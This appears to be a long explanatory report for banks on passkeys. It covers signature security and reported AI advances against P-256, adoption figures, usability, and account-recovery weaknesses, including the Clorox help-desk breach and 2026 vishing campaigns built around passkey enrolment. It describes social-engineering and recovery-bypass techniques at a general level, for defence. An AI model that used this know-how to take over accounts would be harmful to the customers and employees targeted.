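These errors are easy to miss because a site that skips a check still lets its real users in. The researchers found more problems on higher-ranked sites, the opposite of what they had expected. KuppingerCole suggests that large sites have more ways to sign in and more old code, and so more places to leave out a check.

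The results are a serious warning about individual sites, but the researchers did not break the passkey standard itself. A site can correct its own error for all users at once. The researchers reported critical and high-severity flaws to 61 sites and gave the sites at least six months to fix them before publication. Their tool is public, so a bank can run the same tests before launch and after each major change.

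Better AI could make this weakness more important, because finding a missing check takes patience and technical skill, and AI can supply both to attackers and defenders. A bank that tests its own sign-in has an advantage because it can fix what it finds.

### Could better AI break the signature?

More persuasive AI does not weaken the signature, but AI that is good at mathematics might find a way to forge it.

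Most passkeys use the ECDSA signature algorithm with the P-256 elliptic curve. The private key is a large number, *d*. The public key is a point on the curve, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known starting point. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but working backwards from *Q* to *d* should take about 2^128 steps with the best published methods, which is far beyond any existing computer. Anyone who found a fast way to do this could sign in as the customer without deceiving her.

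In October 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that AI might make ECDSA unsafe within months. Yehuda Lindell, who leads cryptography at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to say so without evidence, though he agreed that AI might make major progress. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily covered the dispute in *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？* (胡, 2026).

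The warning looked much more plausible by early December. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). These newer algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers and do not rely on elliptic curves. The NSA said in its notice that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large technology companies backed the call, while British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

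The companies and agencies have not published the discovery, but much of the speculation concerns P-256. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if the attack still needs far too much computing power to be practical. An attack on P-256 that took 2^90 steps would count as a break, but nobody would use that much computing power to steal one customer's savings. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that Schneier thinks the discovery almost certainly does not expose working systems.

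The timeline *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) concludes that P-256 is probably much weaker than intended, but acknowledges that no public paper gives the details. It also cites the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's view that P-256's absence from the NSA's list of approved algorithms is weak evidence against it, because the agency dropped it a decade ago. Accounts also conflict over whether RSA, an older algorithm that some passkeys use, is affected. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) says it is not, but Cloudflare's chief executive, who was briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it is.

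At the US government's request, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused their AI research into breaking encryption, according to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This may slow progress for a while, but other people could still find the same attack.

#### What a practical attack would mean for passkeys

Even if P-256 were easy to break, ordinary phishing would still fail, because a fake site would receive neither a signature nor the customer's public key. A criminal would first have to get the public key, for instance by stealing the bank's database. Such a database is useless for signing in today, but it would be as dangerous as a list of passwords if P-256 were easy to break.

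The effort needed to attack each victim would depend on details that are still secret. If the attack needed many signatures from the same device, as int08h suggests it might, most customers would be hard to target. If it needed one enormous calculation that worked for every P-256 key, attacking each further victim could take little extra effort.

Forged website certificates are another concern. A browser accepts that it has reached the bank's real domain because a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, has signed the site's certificate. A criminal who could forge that signature and redirect a customer's connection could run a fake site that appeared to be on the bank's domain, and the customer's passkey would work on it. Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to int08h.

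Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. An old sign-in signature is useless to them, because the site will never accept the same challenge again. Sites therefore have until an attack becomes practical to replace their users' passkeys.

#### Moving to new algorithms

The US standards agency, NIST, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments set deadlines for adopting them that run to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*). More recent plans had aimed for 2029, but the advice is now to move as soon as possible (Kelley, 2026, *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The NSA's 1 January deadline for national security systems does not cover a bank's consumer passkeys.

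In *Passkeys in the post-quantum era*, Thiers (2026) points out that as well as changing the signature algorithm, the industry must update how authenticators prove what kind of device they are, the certificates behind that proof, and the secure connections between devices. Small hardware security keys may have difficulty handling post-quantum algorithms, which generally use larger cryptographic keys and signatures.

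Customers will also have to take part, because an existing passkey cannot switch algorithms and each site will need to register a new one. People have 5 billion passkeys in active use, according to the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026). Sites have been slow to update their settings. In the USENIX study, all but one of the tested sites still requested outdated algorithms.

The replacements may have weaknesses too. Kelley notes that Anthropic recently published four papers on the kind of mathematics behind some post-quantum algorithms, although the papers do not show that the algorithms are unsafe. Sites should therefore make it easy to change algorithms again. Lindell recommends combining several algorithms, so an attacker would have to break all of them.

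None of this is a good reason to delay passkeys or return to texted codes. Petersson recommends treating P-256 as suspect and replacing it according to a plan, but still considers a hardware key one of the best defences available. Criminals can already relay a texted code with ready-made tools, whereas nobody has publicly shown how to forge a P-256 signature.

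## Getting people to use passkeys: adoption figures and usability studies

A passkey fully protects against phishing only if the site no longer accepts anything a criminal could collect on a fake page. Published adoption figures range from about one in ten to three in four, mostly because they count different things.

### Five ways to count adoption

"Adoption" can refer to any of five quantities:

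- **Sites offering passkeys**: the share of websites where a user can sign in with one.
- **Accounts eligible**: the share of accounts that could have a passkey.
- **Accounts enrolled**: the share that have at least one.
- **Sign-ins made with passkeys**: the share of all sign-ins, so people who sign in often count for more.
- **Accounts with no phishable route left**: the share that accept no password, texted code, emailed link or other fallback that a criminal could capture.

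Only the last measures full protection, because a phishing page can ask for whatever the real site still accepts.

Bhardwaj and Sastry built a crawler that looked for passkey support on the 100,000 most popular websites. They report that 11.3% support passkeys, although their counts (9,397 of about 78,200 sites the crawler could reach) give 12%. About three quarters of the supporting sites offer "Sign in with Google", which counts as passkey support because the user may have a passkey for her Google account. The site cannot detect whether she used the passkey or typed her Google password.

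Many of the sites without passkeys do not need them because they have no accounts. Depending on the sites' popularity, 58% to 71% of those without passkeys had some form of sign-in, so probably 16% to 19% of sites with accounts support passkeys. The crawler also missed some sites that support passkeys, including 20 of the 163 that a public directory lists as accepting them.

The census found passkey support on 312 of 847 banking and financial sites (37%), a higher rate than for sites overall. Support is more common still among the largest consumer services. SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026) reports that about one in four major apps and services, including Netflix and Spotify, has no passkeys. It cites a site that the security researcher Scott Helme set up to embarrass companies that don't offer them.

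The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) reports results from a confidential survey of nine member companies (Amazon, Google, LY Corporation, Mercari, Microsoft, NTT Docomo, PayPal, Target and TikTok). On average, 93% of their accounts were eligible for a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. The FIDO Alliance exists to promote passkeys, and these companies had already offered them for one to three years, so most other companies are probably well behind. The alliance has since published a 2026 edition, so these figures are last year's.

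Neither the Index nor the census counts the accounts that no longer have a phishable way in. But Bhardwaj and Sastry found that the major providers mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords and older forms of multi-factor authentication, which suggests that the number is small.

### Following 1,000 accounts

Suppose a company with 1,000 customer accounts matches the Index averages. Each customer signs in ten times a month, and one in ten customers with a passkey has turned off every other sign-in method. The one-in-ten figure is invented because the Index doesn't include one.

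| Quantity | Published figure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sites offering passkeys | 11.3% of popular sites | The company offers them, so all 1,000 accounts are at such a site |
| Accounts eligible | 93% | 930 accounts |
| Accounts enrolled | 36% | 360 accounts |
| Sign-ins made with passkeys | 26% | 2,600 of 10,000 a month |
| Accounts with no phishable route left | None in the Index or the census | 36 accounts, on the invented assumption |

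The 360 customers with passkeys sign in 3,600 times a month, but only 2,600 of those sign-ins use a passkey. For the other 1,000, they use another method, perhaps because they are on a different device.

If a criminal sends all 1,000 customers to a convincing fake page, 964 could type in something the criminal can use. They include 324 whom the company would report as having adopted passkeys, though some of these 324 may become suspicious when the page asks for a password they no longer use.

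A company can find its own figure for the last row without a survey, by counting the accounts for which its servers would reject every phishable method, including any that customers can reach through "try another way".

The figures are also easy to misquote. Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success* gives the 36% as a share of eligible accounts, but the Index gives it as a share of all accounts. In the example, this would mean 335 enrolled accounts instead of 360, an error that is small only because nearly every account is eligible.

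### Surveys of consumers

Surveys produce much higher numbers. In April 2026, Sapio Research surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries for the FIDO Alliance, and 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. The share ranged from 64% in France to 88% in China and India. About half (49%) said they used passkeys "whenever possible" or "most of the time".

Unlike the Index, which describes accounts, these answers describe people, so someone with one passkey and 80 passwords counts toward the 75%. The survey was also online and included only adults who regularly sign in to websites or apps. Shamas (2026), the FIDO Alliance's chief marketing officer, describes the 49% as nearly half the world's population, even though that population includes billions of people the survey did not cover.

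Self-reports can be wrong too. A person who unlocks her banking app with a fingerprint may believe she is using a passkey when the app has only stored her password. The survey's margin of error, 0.9 percentage points, reflects chance in who was asked and doesn't include such mistakes.

Dashlane, a password manager, publishes yearly figures from its customers' use of passkeys, which are a useful check on what people say about their own use. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 57% of Dashlane's users had at least one passkey stored in the year to June 2026. People who install a password manager probably care more about sign-in than most, so one would expect them to be ahead of the general public, but their figure is 18 points below what the public reports about itself. Some of them will have passkeys in Apple's or Google's password manager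 that Dashlane cannot see, which may explain part of the gap.

Dashlane's records also show that passkeys were used for 28% of logins to Google, 18% to PayPal, 17% to Amazon and 8% to eBay. These shares are close to or below the Index's 26%, even though Dashlane also has a commercial interest in passkeys. All four sites offer passkeys, so unavailability cannot explain why most sign-ins still use another method.

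More than 500 million Amazon customers use passwordless sign-in, according to GadgetBond's *Amazon expands passkey support across its apps and browsers* (2026). But in Dashlane's data, only one in six Amazon logins uses a passkey.

Passkey use is growing quickly, though. The share of Dashlane users with a passkey rose from 20% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, according to SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year, Google, Amazon lead in authentications* (2025). Passkey sign-ins through Dashlane grew from 1.3 million a month in 2025 to 2.5 million a month in 2026.

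### Surveys of employers

The FIDO Alliance's 2026 report also covers 1,400 people who make decisions about employee sign-in at organisations with at least 500 staff. It found that 68% of the organisations had deployed passkeys, were deploying them or were running a pilot. That figure could include pilots involving only a dozen people in the IT department.

According to the same report, employees at 57% of organisations mostly signed in with a phishable method. The main method was a password with an authenticator app at 28% of organisations, a password with a texted or emailed code at 18%, and a password alone at 11%. A passkey was the main method at 30%, and a smart card or certificate at 12%.

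However, the report is inconsistent about which organisations the 57% covers. The executive summary gives it as a share of those "that have deployed passkeys", while the results section gives it as a share of all 1,400 surveyed. The second is more likely to be right, because the report marks questions that only some organisations answered, and this one is unmarked.

The difference matters to anyone using the figure to predict what will happen after a rollout. If the 57% covers every organisation, it includes the 32% that have not started, most of which presumably use passwords. If all of them do, the other 25% have at least begun a pilot but still mainly use a phishable method. They make up 37% of the organisations that have begun, a far better result than the summary implies. Even so, the figure covers only the method employees use most often, and an organisation that mainly uses passkeys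 may still accept a password from a criminal.

The summary also lists "45% faster login times" and "35% reductions in helpdesk costs" as benefits. In the results, however, 45% is the share of organisations that reported faster logins, and 35% is the share that reported fewer password-reset requests. The report does not give the size of either improvement. Only 32% of organisations that had begun a rollout reported fewer phishing incidents, though many of them were still running pilots or accepting passwords.

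An earlier FIDO survey, conducted in the US and UK in September 2024, found that 87% of companies had rolled out passkeys or were doing so (FIDO Alliance (2025)). The later survey, which found 68%, covers eight more countries, so the fall does not mean that companies have given up on passkeys.

Yubico, which sells hardware keys, and Okta, which sells sign-in software, asked 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries how they sign in at work. The most common answer was a username and password (43%), even though 87% knew about passkeys (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). This is another vendor survey, but it suggests that lack of awareness is a poor explanation for slow adoption.

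### Are passkeys easier to use?

The companies in the Passkey Index reported that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Passkey sign-ins took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 seconds for traditional multi-factor authentication.

These figures come from customers signing in to real accounts, which makes them more relevant than laboratory results, but they compare different people in different situations. People who use passkeys have chosen to set them up and have them on the device they are using, while the other group includes people who have forgotten a password or are signing in on a new computer. Some failed password attempts may also be criminals guessing, which should fail. The "other methods" include one-time codes and "Sign in with Google", so the figures do not compare passkeys with any single alternative.

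A fairer test would offer each customer, at random, either a passkey or a password with a code, and count everyone in each group, including those who could not finish the setup. The 23-second difference is large enough that passkeys would probably still be faster for routine sign-ins. The 30-point difference in success rates is more doubtful, because it depends heavily on who tries each method.

Academic studies suggest that people have more trouble setting up and understanding passkeys and security keys than signing in with them. In a review of this research, Bhardwaj and Sastry cite a 2020 comparison by Lyastani and colleagues, which found that security keys protected users well but were complicated to set up. They also cite work in which people found passkeys more convenient than passwords but were confused about how passkeys sync between devices. In another study they cite, people misunderstood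 how sites use fingerprints and what gets stored in the cloud.

Customers who don't know where their passkeys are stored may go back to using passwords. Suppose a customer creates a passkey on her work laptop, and Chrome saves it in Google's password manager. That evening she opens the bank's site on her iPhone, which looks in Apple's password manager and finds nothing. She concludes that the passkey is broken and uses her password. The bank can help by telling her where the passkey is saved when she creates it, and by offering to create a second one when she next signs in on the phone.

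Many sites also make passkeys hard to find. Intuit users have to open the security settings and then the two-factor authentication page to add one. Microsoft puts the option under "More sign-in options", and on Google's sign-in page it appears only when the user clicks in the email field. The crawler found visible text or a button for passkeys on the login pages of only 4.5% of the sites that supported them. Hiding the option until the browser detects a passkey can make sign-in simpler for people who already have one, but it doesn't show other users that passkeys are available.

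Businesses have a commercial reason to replace passwords. In the FIDO Alliance's consumer survey, 47% of respondents said they were likely to abandon a purchase or sign-in if they had forgotten their password. Such answers are weak evidence of lost sales, but a retailer can easily measure how many baskets its own customers abandon at the sign-in page.

### Shared devices, older customers and frontline staff

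Passkeys suit a person who has her own phone and laptop and an account that syncs her passkeys between them, but they work less well when several people share a device. If a family shares a tablet and its PIN, anyone who knows the PIN can use every passkey on it. A customer at a library computer should not create a passkey there. She can scan a code on the screen with her phone, which completes the sign-in over Bluetooth, so the passkey never leaves her phone. This works only if she has her phone with her and the computer has Bluetooth.

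The FIDO Alliance's survey provides little evidence about older customers. It breaks its results down by country and region but not by age, and only 14% of respondents were retired. By design, it also leaves out people who seldom sign in to anything, whom a bank must still serve. A customer whose only device is an old phone has no other device to sync a passkey to, and if his daughter sets one up for him on her own phone, she controls the account. To find out whether its older customers can manage, a bank should test the setup with them, on their own devices, before setting a deadline.

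Hospitals and factories have shared devices and other obstacles to using passkeys. Among organisations that named technical barriers to passkeys, 39% told the FIDO Alliance that shared devices were a problem. In a 2017 study cited by SC Media, 73.6% of medical staff admitted having obtained a colleague's password. Nurses and laboratory technicians who wear gloves would also have to take them off to use a fingerprint reader.

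Only 7% of healthcare organisations had fully moved clinical and other staff to passwordless sign-in, and another 23% expected to finish within two years, according to *Passwordless authentication at top of healthcare IT leaders’ priorities, report shows* (Law, 2026). The figures come from a survey of over 200 IT and security leaders by Imprivata, a company that sells access systems to hospitals. Of those leaders, 85% rated passwordless sign-in as highly important. The most common barriers were integration with existing systems (57%), acceptance and training among clinicians (52%) and regulation (51%).

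A hardware key that nurses tap on a reader would suit a ward better than a passkey on a personal phone, because it works with gloves on and they can carry it between computers. Staff could still lend each other keys, but this is more limited than sharing a password, because only one person can use a key at a time and its owner will soon want it back.

### Why employers delay

Old software is the barrier employers mention most. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 38% cited compatibility with older internal systems, 35% cited getting a budget approved, and 33% cited restoring access after someone loses a device. A company may have an old payroll program that accepts only a password, and replacing it costs far more than the passkeys do. The company can often put the program behind a sign-in page that requires a passkey, provided staff cannot reach the program any other way.

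Of the organisations that had not gone fully passwordless, 16% said the main reason was that passwords with multi-factor authentication were good enough for now. They are mistaken if their second factor is a code that a criminal can relay. Another 16% cited legacy systems as their main reason, 16% cited account recovery, and 14% cited employee disruption. Because the answers are spread so evenly, no single improvement to passkeys would persuade most of these organisations.

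Of the organisations with no plans to introduce passkeys in the next two years, 24% said they were waiting for the technology and standards to mature, the most common reason given. The recent doubts about P-256 may lead more of them to wait.

Resistance from staff seems manageable in most places. Of the organisations that saw employee buy-in as a barrier, 53% called it a minor factor that some training would resolve, while 8% had delayed their rollout because of it. American employers reported more trouble, with 43% describing active resistance and 15% reporting a delay. These figures reflect managers' views, and employees might give a different account.

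### Defaults and mandates

People tend to keep the sign-in method they are first given. About half of the professionals in the Yubico and Okta survey received a username and password when they started their current job. The two companies recommend giving new staff a phishing-resistant method on their first day, which would also increase sales of such methods. The advice is still sound, because new employees have no old habit to give up and are already meeting with IT.

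The best-known consumer example of a default is Google, which made passkeys the default sign-in method for personal accounts in 2023. Passkey logins to Google by Dashlane users then grew by 352% in a year, according to Techlicious, and made up about half of all the passkey logins Dashlane recorded. Phones and browsers also improved their passkey support over the same period, among other changes, so the default does not explain all of the growth. Still, Google's 28% share of logins is more than three times eBay's, and the evidence that defaults increase passkey use is clear enough to justify copying Google.

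That 28% also means that most Google logins in Dashlane's data still did not use a passkey three years after the default changed, because users could carry on as before. Users can also decline prompts. A little under half of consumers told the FIDO Alliance that they usually set up a passkey when a site asks them to.

The British government is adding passkeys to GOV.UK One Login, the sign-in system for its online services, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav (2026), in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). This will make many more accounts eligible for passkeys. But passkeys are an alternative to passwords there, so the number of accounts that can't be phished will grow only if the government also removes passwords or lets users remove them.

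Mandates go further, but few consumer companies have imposed one. LY Corporation has announced that Yahoo Japan users must switch to passkeys by spring 2027, and Japanese regulators already require securities firms to use phishing-resistant sign-in. Employers such as Cloudflare can move faster because they control their employees' devices and can withdraw access.

A bank can introduce a passkey mandate in stages. It could first offer passkeys right after customers sign in with a code they had to wait for. Once customers have used passkeys on two devices for about a month, the bank could switch off their passwords and codes, starting with those who hold large balances or have already been targeted. Finally, it could set a deadline for everyone else. This approach adds fully protected accounts before the deadline, whereas raising enrolment without switching off passwords and codes might add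 none.

Some people will still be unable to use passkeys after a deadline. At the nine companies in the Passkey Index, 7% of accounts were not eligible for passkeys. At a bank with 10 million customers, the same share would be 700,000 people. Sending each of them a $30 hardware key would cost $21 million before support costs, and some would be unable to use the key either. The bank could let those customers keep a password and a code but set a lower limit on transfers to new recipients, so that a criminal who phished one of them could steal less.

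## Account recovery, enrolment and help desks

A bank that has stopped using passwords and texted codes must still let customers back into their accounts when they lose their phones, and let them register passkeys on new ones. Fraudsters can therefore also try to get in through account recovery and enrolment (registering a new way to sign in).

### Combining routes with "and" and "or"

If a site requires both a password and a texted code, a criminal must get both, but if it accepts either a passkey or a password, he needs only the easier one. Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*, write these rules for combining proofs of identity as logical expressions, which makes weak combinations easy to find.

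In their notation, X is access to the account, K a passkey, P the password, E a code or link sent by email, and S a texted code. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and X ⇐ K means that a passkey is enough for access. Take a site that accepts a passkey or a password, and that resets the password for anyone who can open the customer's email:

- Sign-in: X ⇐ K ∨ P
- Password reset: P ⇐ E
- Combined: X ⇐ K ∨ P ∨ E

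A criminal who gets into her email can take over the account without her passkey or her old password.

A password reset can also undo two-factor sign-in. Suppose a site asks for a password and a texted code but lets customers reset the password with only a texted code. A criminal who can receive a customer's texts can then reset her password and sign in, even though she still has to supply both the password and a code every time she signs in.

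To see how much the weaker route matters, suppose a bank has 10,000 customers. In a year, criminals could get hold of one customer's passkey, 200 customers' email accounts and 100 customers' backup codes (saved for emergencies). The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the thefts are unrelated.

| What the bank accepts | Accounts criminals could enter in a year |
|---|---|
| A passkey only | 1 |
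| A passkey, or a reset by email | About 201 |
| A passkey, or a reset that needs both email and a backup code | About 3 |

Making the passkey ten times safer would protect about one more customer, while fixing the email reset would protect about 200. In practice the last figure in the table would be more than three, because someone who types an email password into a fake page may well type in a backup code too.

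### Weak routes on major sites

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 50 major sites in shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email between August and October 2024. Forty-nine of the sites let customers sign in with a single proof of identity. At 44 of those 49, access to the customer's email was enough to get into the account, usually by resetting the password. Fifteen of the 49 accepted passkeys, but no site relied on passkeys alone, and email access was enough to get in at all 15.

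Two-factor sign-in was available at 33 sites, but only one required it. At 12 of the 33, a criminal could still take over an account by stealing a single proof other than a passkey, because the site accepted that proof both as the second factor and for resetting the password. The proof was a texted code at nine sites, email at six and an authenticator app at two (some sites accepted more than one). Someone with the customer's unlocked phone, including the email on it, could get into accounts at all 33.

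These results may overstate how easily a stranger could get in. Wang and colleagues left out the extra checks that some sites make when a sign-in looks unusual, and they assumed that the criminal already knew personal details such as the customer's date of birth. But they did not contact customer support, which is another possible way in. They tested only five financial sites, too few to say much about banks.

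A reset link is only as safe as the inbox that receives it, so a customer who will secure only one account should choose her email. She should add passkeys and remove the password and texted codes wherever the provider allows it.

### When researchers reported a lost phone

Many customers who lose a phone ask support staff for help. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, tested how sites respond. In August and September 2022 they created accounts on 71 sites, turned on multi-factor authentication and waited a week. They then tried to get back in with access to the email inbox but without the second factor or any backup codes. If a site had no automatic recovery procedure, they told its support team that they had lost a bag containing their phone and wallet.

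They recovered 37 of the 71 accounts (52.1%), lost 30, and received no answer about the other four. Access to the email inbox was enough to recover 26 of the 37. Wang and colleagues cite this study as showing that email access alone recovered 52.1% of the accounts, but the correct figure is 37% (26 of 71).

The researchers recovered ten accounts after supplying facts such as the account's creation date or their organisation's address. Many such facts are public or can be found in the inbox, and a criminal with a language model can collect them quickly. Security questions have a similar weakness and also lock out honest users. In a 2009 experiment that Amft and colleagues cite, acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users forgot their own answers within six months.

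Sites often did not follow their own rules. Nine restored access after explicitly warning that they would not. The researchers also lost access to six other accounts without any warning. Of the 39 accounts that had backup codes, the researchers recovered 22 without using them.

The sites had little reason to be strict, because the accounts were new and empty. Some let the researchers in on the grounds that an unused account held nothing worth protecting, and others, for the same reason, told them to open a new one. The sample also excluded banks and other services that required an existing contract. But the researchers recovered half of the accounts at sites that are useless without payment details, so lax recovery is not confined to trivial services.

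### The shift from email to phone calls

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigates break-ins at companies and other organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in through voice phishing in 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, second only to the exploitation of software flaws (32%). Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% in 2024, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026).

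Mandiant's explanation is that attackers have moved to live conversations because automated controls have become better at stopping emails but handle conversations much less well. This is plausible, but the figures are shares of the cases that one company investigated. They exclude fraud against consumers and do not show whether the total number of phishing emails fell. The 11% also combines calls to help desks with calls to other staff.

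### How callers got into Clorox

In August 2023, attackers broke into the American cleaning-products company Clorox by phoning its help desk. Most of what is known comes from the lawsuit Clorox filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that ran the help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* sets out the allegations. Cognizant disputes that it was to blame.

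On 11 August a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password for Okta, the company's sign-in software. The help-desk agent told him to connect to the company's private network first. When he said he had no password for that either, the agent reset both passwords. In a partial transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the agent says, "let me provide the password to you OK?"

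The caller then said his multi-factor authentication was not working, and the agent reset that too. In two more calls the same day, the help desk repeated the resets. It also changed the phone number that received the employee's texted codes.

The attackers used this account to study the company and pick a second employee, who worked in IT security. The help desk reset that employee's multi-factor authentication too, which gave the attackers privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered them after three hours, but it had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million and has recovered $100 million from insurers. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* attributes the attack to Scattered Spider, a hacking group also blamed for attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and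 Co-op.

Clorox says its rules required agents to use an identity verification tool or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the manager's name and the account's username. Agents were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after a reset. According to the lawsuit, the agents did none of this. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

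The verification tool might well have stopped the caller, but the two questions probably would not have, since many managers' names are easy to find on a professional networking site. Whoever was to blame, the agents were evidently able to replace every credential on an account without completing a check. Clorox's rule worked only if each agent remembered to follow it. If the reset software had stayed locked until the tool confirmed the caller's identity, the caller could not have obtained a reset by being polite and persistent.

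### Fake passkey set-up calls in 2026

The attacker at Clorox deceived the help desk by posing as an employee, but in a series of campaigns since spring 2026, attackers have called employees while posing as the help desk. The caller says the employee must urgently set up a passkey or update her sign-in settings, and directs her to a copy of her employer's sign-in page.

*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a voice phishing ("vishing") campaign that Okta has followed since April. The attackers target users of Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations. While an employee follows the attacker's fake instructions for creating a passkey, the attacker signs in as her and probably registers his own passkey on her real account. Microsoft then sends her a genuine email about the new passkey, which she ignores because she thinks she created it. Okta inferred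 this from the attackers' phishing software and did not observe the takeovers.

Microsoft's *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (2026) covers similar attacks since May and finds that the passkey is often only a pretext. Some callers wanted a password and code. Others persuaded the employee to approve the attacker's session on Microsoft's genuine site, where a passkey offers little protection because the address is correct. The attackers then typically added their own phone number or authenticator app to the account so they could return.

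The security company Arctic Wolf found hundreds of web addresses imitating real companies in a wave of similar attacks. The callers most often targeted directors, vice-presidents and other executives (Markovic, 2026, *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*).

*New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a phishing kit that can register a passkey on an employee's account, so the attacker can still get in after the employee changes her password and her employer ends all open sessions. The employer must therefore also check every sign-in method on the account and remove any that the employee did not add.

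An attacker's passkey is dangerous because the site accepted a phished password and code as sufficient proof for registering it. The passkey itself is technically as sound as anyone else's.

### What is known about AI's part

There is little evidence that these attacks depended on AI. By Clorox's account, the caller gained access simply by asking. Neither Okta's report nor Microsoft's description of the calls mentions AI, and Okta describes a labour-intensive operation in which a caller talks to the employee while an operator, possibly a second person, chooses which page the employee sees next. Kutscher blames most intrusions on human and systemic failures, and writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Mandiant does report that attackers use AI to research targets and personalise their deception.

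AI could still make such calls far more common. If each call takes one or two skilled people, labour probably limits how many employees a group can call in a day. An AI system that could hold the conversation and operate the fake pages would remove most of that limit. Voice cloning would help attackers least at a large outsourced help desk, where the agents have never heard the employee speak. It would help them more at a small firm whose IT manager knows everyone and trusts a familiar voice.

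### Six ways to strengthen recovery

The table compares six remedies. The answers about cloned voices and forged documents are inferences from how each remedy works, not results of trials.

| Remedy | Survives a cloned voice? | Survives a forged document? | Main cost | Who may be locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several credentials per user | Yes | Yes | A second device or key | People with one device, or who lose everything at once |
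| Call-back to a registered number | Yes, if the owner still controls the number | Usually | Agents' time | People who have lost their phone |
| Waiting period with notice | Yes, if the owner sees and understands the notice | Yes, on the same condition | Days without access | Anyone with an urgent need |
| Second approver | Yes, if the approver signs in to approve | Yes, on the same condition | The approver's time | People with nobody available to approve |
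| In-person or document check | Yes | In person, often; from a photo, poorly | Staff, premises and travel | People without documents or unable to travel |
| Limits on a recovered account | Yes, by reducing the loss | Yes, by reducing the loss | Delayed payments and work | Nobody completely |

#### Several credentials per user

Account recovery works best when the customer doesn't need a help desk. A customer with passkeys on her phone and laptop can lose the phone, sign in on the laptop and register a replacement without anyone having to judge whether a voice or document is genuine. Every extra credential gives attackers another possible way into the account, but a second passkey adds little risk because it is very strong.

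This costs nothing for people who already own two devices. Others would need a spare hardware key, and Amft and colleagues point out that advice to buy several keys excludes people who can't afford them. They also found that 179 of the 1,303 sites whose help pages they studied accepted hardware keys or similar tokens for sign-in, but none listed them as a recovery method.

Backup codes are cheaper, but people lose them, and criminals can use a fake page to steal them. Of the 39 sites that gave the researchers codes, only six tried to check that the researchers had saved them. A bank could ask for one code a few weeks after issuing the set, while the customer can still sign in and replace any lost codes.

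The site must also protect the page where users add credentials. It could require a signature from an existing passkey before accepting a new one. A criminal with only a phished password and code could not supply that signature. Okta recommends restricting changes to sign-in methods based on the user's network, device and existing credentials. A new employee has no passkey yet, so the employer could register her first one at her induction, on a device it has just given her.

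#### Call-back to a registered number

In a call-back, the agent hangs up and calls the number on file. Even a perfect imitation of the employee's voice doesn't help a criminal who can't answer her phone. The check fails if he has hijacked the number, perhaps by showing a forged document at a phone shop, or if the help desk has just replaced it at his request, as happened at Clorox. Agents should therefore never change the number during a recovery call, and should not rely on one that changed recently.

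The real owner might also answer the help desk's call and approve a criminal's request. The criminal could have phoned her first, posing as IT, and told her to expect a call about a routine reset. The agent should say exactly what is about to happen ("someone is asking to replace your password and register a new phone") and ask whether she made the request herself.

A call-back adds only a few minutes to each request, but it doesn't work for people who have lost their phones, which is a common reason for needing recovery. A replacement SIM card can take a long time to arrive, especially for someone who is travelling. An employer can call the employee's manager instead, but a bank has to offer another route. That route must be at least as secure as the call-back, because criminals will claim to have lost their phones in order to use it.

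#### A waiting period with notice to the owner

Three of the sites in the lockout study waited between three and 14 days before switching off multi-factor authentication. They sent several warnings in the meantime so that the real owner could stop an impostor.

This works only if the owner receives the warnings. Wang and colleagues note that a criminal who controls the inbox or phone can delete them. A bank should send notices through every available channel, including the app on any device that is still signed in and, for large balances, a letter. As the Okta case shows, a victim can also misread a genuine notice. "A new passkey was added" is easy to mistake for confirmation of a routine task. A better notice would say that a new device can now open the account, describe the device and its location, and include a button to block it.

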